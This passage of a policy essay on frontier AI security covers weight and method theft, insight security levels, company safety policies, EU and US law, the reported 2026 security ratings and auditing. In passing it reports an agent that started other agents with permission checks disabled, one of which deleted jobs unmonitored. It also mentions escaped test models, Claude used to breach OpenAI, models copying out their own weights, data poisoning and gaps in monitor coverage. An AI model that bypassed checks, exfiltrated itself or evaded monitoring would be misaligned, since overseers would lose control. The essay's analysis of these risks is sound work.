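In their July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still list model extraction as a way to steal research methods. They cite a 2025 survey of attacks that use queries to copy a model's behaviour or learn about its architecture and parameters, but give no example of anyone recovering a complete production language model. Experts interviewed for RAND's earlier study of weights disagreed widely about how plausible such attacks were. For now, a rival who wants the reference model's skills would do better to distil them than to try to recover its weights.

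### Ideas small enough to say aloud

Research methods can be as valuable as weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival two years behind that learned all the missing methods could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing it would otherwise need.

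A rival that obtains a developer's training methods would still need chips, data and capable engineers to use them, whereas someone who steals weights can run the model almost immediately. But the methods can improve every model the rival trains afterwards, while a stolen model gradually becomes outdated.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors, of which 38 came from the earlier study of weights. The six new ones are:

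- drawing secrets out of employees in conversation
- learning them from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading someone's screen over their shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

Most ways to steal a model's capabilities without its weights need little technical skill. At a conference, a stranger might describe a training method slightly wrongly and wait for a correction from a researcher, who may not realise she is revealing a secret. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers who tried to read sensitive information from screens and desks succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

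Internal AI tools can also cause leaks, which is another example of the confused deputy problem. A coding assistant that can read all of the company's code might suggest a secret technique to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

A weight enclave relies on the weight file being large. A 300-word explanation of a new training method takes up about 2 kilobytes, so it would pass through a cap of 25 kilobits per second in under a second. It can also leave without crossing the network, because the researcher who thought of it remembers it, and her colleagues have to know it to use it.

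Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore base their five insight security levels on compartments. Each level is meant to stop the same class of attacker as the matching weight security level, and adds to that level's protections.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, private test versions of internal models |
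| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, labelled documents, no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Ordinary state operations | Encryption between compartments, strict travel rules, planted false information to trace leaks |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | No one in more than one top compartment, no remote work, living quarters on site |

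The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, which mostly follow good existing practice. They disagreed about whether the benefits of the higher levels would justify the disruption.

A developer doesn't have to protect methods as strictly as weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. Some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them, so restricting access to them would slow research for little benefit. Strict compartments make more sense for the few methods that rivals are unlikely to find on their own for years.

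## Company commitments, law and outside checks

Little of the protection described so far is compulsory. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private developers, the SL5 draft is not binding, and a developer that ignores both can save money and move faster. The main pressures on developers to adopt these protections are their own published commitments and a few recent laws. Both depend on someone being able to check whether developers comply.

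### What five developers promise

The largest developers publish safety policies that call for stronger protection as models gain more dangerous abilities. The Anthropic entry below reflects its 2026 documents, and the other entries reflect policies the companies published in 2025. Developers revise these documents often.

| Company | Attackers it plans to stop | RAND level named | What triggers stronger security |
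| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies | SL4, as a recommendation for the whole industry | Help with novel biological or chemical weapons, or automated research |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | No fixed list | None | "High" or "Critical" ability in areas such as biology and hacking |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Those that match the RAND level | SL2 to SL4, as recommendations | SL2 for help with weapons or hacking, SL3 or SL4 for AI research |
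| Meta (February 2025) | No fixed list | None | A model it judges to be high or critical risk |
| xAI (August 2025) | Motivated non-state attackers | None | None stated |

None of the five companies unconditionally promises to stop a state attacker. Meta's policy limits security for its most dangerous models to what is technically feasible and commercially practicable, so Meta can reject a measure as too expensive. OpenAI's policy requires it to halt further development of a model with "Critical" abilities, but only until it has specified suitable protections, which it chooses itself. xAI's promise is the shortest, but an outsider could test it more easily than most because it names an attacker.

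In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with excellent security but a vague policy would score poorly.

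### From ASL-3 to version 3

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Early versions required any model that crossed a capability threshold to have a matching standard of protection, regardless of what competitors did. The company first applied the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution before it had established that the model needed it. That month it also narrowed the standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, which led to the dispute over cloud companies' staff.

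Since version 3 took effect in February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has separated what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. SL4 appears only among the industry recommendations, and the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

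Anthropic also promises that, if its models can automate AI research, it will fund and complete "moonshot" security projects and keep central logs of all critical development work. AI would search these logs for threats from people and from models. The company publishes a roadmap of further goals, which it describes as public targets it will grade itself on rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic justifies the change by citing a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops to build protections while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace. The argument has some force for theft. If two developers have equally good models, and one reaches SL4 at great expense while the other stays at SL2, a state will steal from the second and the public will be hardly any safer. But the argument doesn't work for a developer with a clear lead, because a thief can't get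 an equally good model elsewhere. It also doesn't justify skipping cheap measures, such as two-person control in a data centre.

In its policy, Anthropic says it will try to stay in line with the industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. But it can't inspect a rival's data centre, so without outside checks it may never have that confidence.

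Anthropic can also change what triggers the stronger measures. Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if they plausibly double the pace of AI progress. The August 2026 risk report has a section on how this threshold changed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found the new wording acceptable but harder to parse. He expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold, or find another way around it, if its model technically crosses that threshold in a way that seems harmless.

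One argument for the new version is that Anthropic expects to keep the promises in it, and a modest promise that a company keeps is more useful than an ambitious one it drops under pressure. The old approach also had results. Anthropic says ASL-3 proved feasible and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. But the current version does not commit the company to being able to stop a state attacker, even after its models can do the work of its researchers.

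### Duties under European law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect each model and its physical infrastructure with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. This duty has applied since August 2025. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers that breach it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

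The Act doesn't define "adequate". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A developer that signs it has to:

1. Write down a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers it expects.
2. Put measures in place that meet the goal. An appendix lists objectives and examples, which cover stored weights, the interfaces that can reach them, and independent security reviews.
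3. Protect against insiders, including models that try to copy out their own weights or sabotage the developer's work.
4. Report serious incidents. For a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights, the first report is due within five days.

The first duty is a problem for any company that leaves states out of its plans, because after years of warnings about state hackers, a frontier developer could hardly claim not to expect them. But the Code doesn't say how well the developer must protect against each attacker, so a regulator would have to argue about what level of protection is appropriate.

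The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one anyone can download. Based on Raschka's December figures, a released model might qualify for the exemption after about three months.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that its protection is adequate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, drew mainly on the Code for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which companies can use as a starting point. METR warns that the example may not fully comply.

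### California and after

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer. They must follow the framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about it. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

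The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is the cost of running the reference cluster for a day. Reputational damage or an investor lawsuit would probably matter more to a company.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. This is a serious gap, because a foreign state could copy the reference model and use it secretly for its own research without the theft itself meeting the definition.

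New York followed with the RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027. It resembles California's law but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) urged the US federal government to go further. Its proposals, published in June, would make any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights reportable within 15 days, whether or not anyone was hurt, along with any deliberate and malicious change to them. Developers would also have to:

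- run a security programme that covers weights, training and serving systems, partners' access and internal development, against both outsiders and insiders
- describe it publicly in general terms, and give a government agency the details on request
- test their own defences regularly, and tell the agency what categories of flaw they found and how far the repairs had got
- certify every year that they had followed their safety framework, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation

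The proposals are better than SB 53 on theft, but weaker on who does the checking. Independent evaluators would review a developer's assessment of four risks, including biological weapons and loss of control, and could ask about safeguards. The developer would still arrange its own security tests. Government agencies would run or join such tests only in trials, "as the field matures". An agency told that a company had found "access control flaws, 80 percent fixed" could not tell whether the remaining 20 percent gave access to the weights.

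### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, RAND's level for stopping crime syndicates and insiders. The rating came from two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and the government should require it.

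Some accounts put the rating lower. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both companies below SL3, rather than "at or below" it. The difference matters because a company at SL3 should be able to stop a well-funded gang from stealing its weights.

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because SL3 depends on facts that outsiders can't see, such as how many people can read the weights and whether the two layers of security are independent. But a reviewer without access can miss flaws as easily as protections, so the lack of access makes the rating less certain but doesn't suggest that the true level is higher.

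Anthropic's own documents also suggest a level close to the reported rating. Its August 2026 risk report excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks from the threats its protections should stop, and says that no frontier developer meets the standard of stopping them. Because Anthropic excludes the most capable insiders, it is not claiming all of SL3, and none of the evidence suggests that either company has reached SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary by attacksurfaceai, also put frontier companies at roughly SL3.

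### What the August report disclosed

Besides egress limits and two-party approval, Anthropic's list of ten controls includes program allowlisting, hardware security keys, checks on each device, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and rules that reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations. These are sensible measures for SL3, but six of the ten have undisclosed caveats, so a reader can't rely on any particular one.

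Anthropic expects protection to get harder, according to ai.rud.is. New computing sites come from providers whose security varies, and models improve faster than defences do. By checking accounts and showing summaries in place of the model's hidden reasoning, the company also makes it harder for rivals to distil the model from its answers, which gives them more reason to steal its weights.

The report also disclosed gaps in monitoring. Anthropic's automated monitor read only 0.2 percent of some internal traffic, and the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise one of its risk ratings all occurred in that traffic. In another case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Neither the employee's use nor the agents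 were monitored, so staff learned of the problem only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record that could confirm it.

Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping those checks. The case is still troubling because if an agent had copied a file, nothing would have been missing for anyone to notice.

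### Three ways to check

An outsider can examine a developer's controls, attack its systems, or study its records and question its staff. Each method gives a different kind of evidence.

In a control audit, the auditor picks a rule and looks for proof that staff follow it. Suppose the developer says that every operation on the reference model's weights needs two approvals. The auditor draws 60 of last year's operations at random and checks the logs for both approvals. If 5 percent of operations lacked an approval, the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1 percent lacked one, the chance is about 6 percent. The audit is therefore likely to catch frequent lapses but miss a single exception arranged by a spy. It also can't find a route to the weights that no rule covers.

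An attack exercise can find such a route. The developer hires a team to try to reach a target, such as a dummy weight file. In September 2026, researchers from the security company Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude and reached its private code, according to *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that the effort was part of a bug-hunting programme. A thief could use such code to plan the next step towards stealing the weights.

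A successful attack proves that a hole exists. A failed one means little unless the team resembled the attacker in question. RAND's attacker budgets show how far such a test can go:

- SL3 (up to $1 million): a developer could run this test at nearly full scale every year.
- SL4 (up to $10 million): this is ten days of running the reference cluster, so the developer could afford the people, but it could not buy a state's wiretaps, legal cover and existing infrastructure.
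- SL5 (up to $1 billion): no company can rehearse this, so a claim to SL5 has to rest on analysis of the design and on tests of its parts.

By paying for a full-scale test and letting the testers publish the result, Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore largely settle the dispute over whether they have reached SL3.

The third method depends on access, which has varied widely. RAND's reviewers reportedly had no access to Anthropic's internal systems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section*, call METR's review of the August report's section on misaligned models "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR expected different terms in future. By contrast, a METR staff member spent three weeks earlier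 in the year attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

Members of Congress have also had trouble getting answers. After the July disclosures about escaped test models, a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office listed questions Anthropic had not fully answered. The questions included what period the 141,006 reviewed test runs covered and whether the company could now say the three reported incidents were the only ones.

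In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a more regular system in a paper on frontier AI auditing. Independent auditors would get deep, secure access to non-public information, verify a company's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with relevant standards. The lowest of the four assurance levels, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

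A regulator needs to know both a developer's security level, which measures how strong its protection is, and its assurance level, which measures how sure an outsider can be of that protection. A developer could have SL4 protection that nobody has checked, or thoroughly audited SL2 protection.

Auditors also add risk. Someone who can read a developer's network plans and list of unfixed flaws is a target for bribery. Outside evaluators can also make mistakes, and the misconfigured test environment that let Claude onto the internet belonged to one. Anthropic's June proposals would require evaluators to protect themselves in proportion to their access. An auditor of weight security can do most of the work on the developer's premises by checking settings and logs and holding interviews, without being able to read the weights.

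A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may look for a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign highly rated ones at random, which would remove much of this temptation.

### How specific should a public requirement be?

Companies have two good reasons to resist detailed public rules: details can help an attacker, and detailed rules become outdated quickly. A thief who knows that an alarm sounds when an account reads ten checkpoints in a day can avoid it by reading nine. A law written in early 2025 that required confidential computing might have approved servers that a device costing under $1,000 defeated that autumn.

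Worse, nobody can show that a company has broken a vague rule. Almost any practice could count as "appropriate security," and "egress limits" could mean a cap on outbound data that would delay the theft of model weights by ten years or by two hours.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design helps a developer decide which security details to keep secret. A protection that fails once an attacker knows it exists was already weak, so a developer loses little by disclosing that it has a hardware cap. Alarm thresholds, unfixed flaws and the network layout are worth hiding because knowing them saves an attacker real work.

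A developer could therefore publish specific claims about what its security achieves and explain how it works only to the auditor. For the reference model, it might state that a criminal group with $1 million should not be able to steal the weights, that the threat model includes cloud companies' technicians but not states, and that copying the full file over the network would take at least 90 days. It would also say who tested these claims, when, with how many people, and whether the testers succeeded. The public would then know what the company has promised. States would learn that the company doesn't expect to stop them, but they presumably know that already.

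The law could follow the same division by specifying the class of attacker that a model of a given ability must withstand and leaving the list of measures to an agency that can update it every year. Europe's Code comes closest because it requires signatories to specify which attackers they aim to withstand, but it lets each company choose its own security goal.

Disclosure rules also must not penalise candour. Anthropic's 186-page report gave journalists and members of Congress plenty to criticise, whereas a competitor's two-page report would have given them almost nothing. Thezvi, who had been sceptical of the reports, changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much more than it had to. If only the companies that volunteer bad news are criticised for it, they will volunteer less, so the rules need to require the same contents from every large developer.
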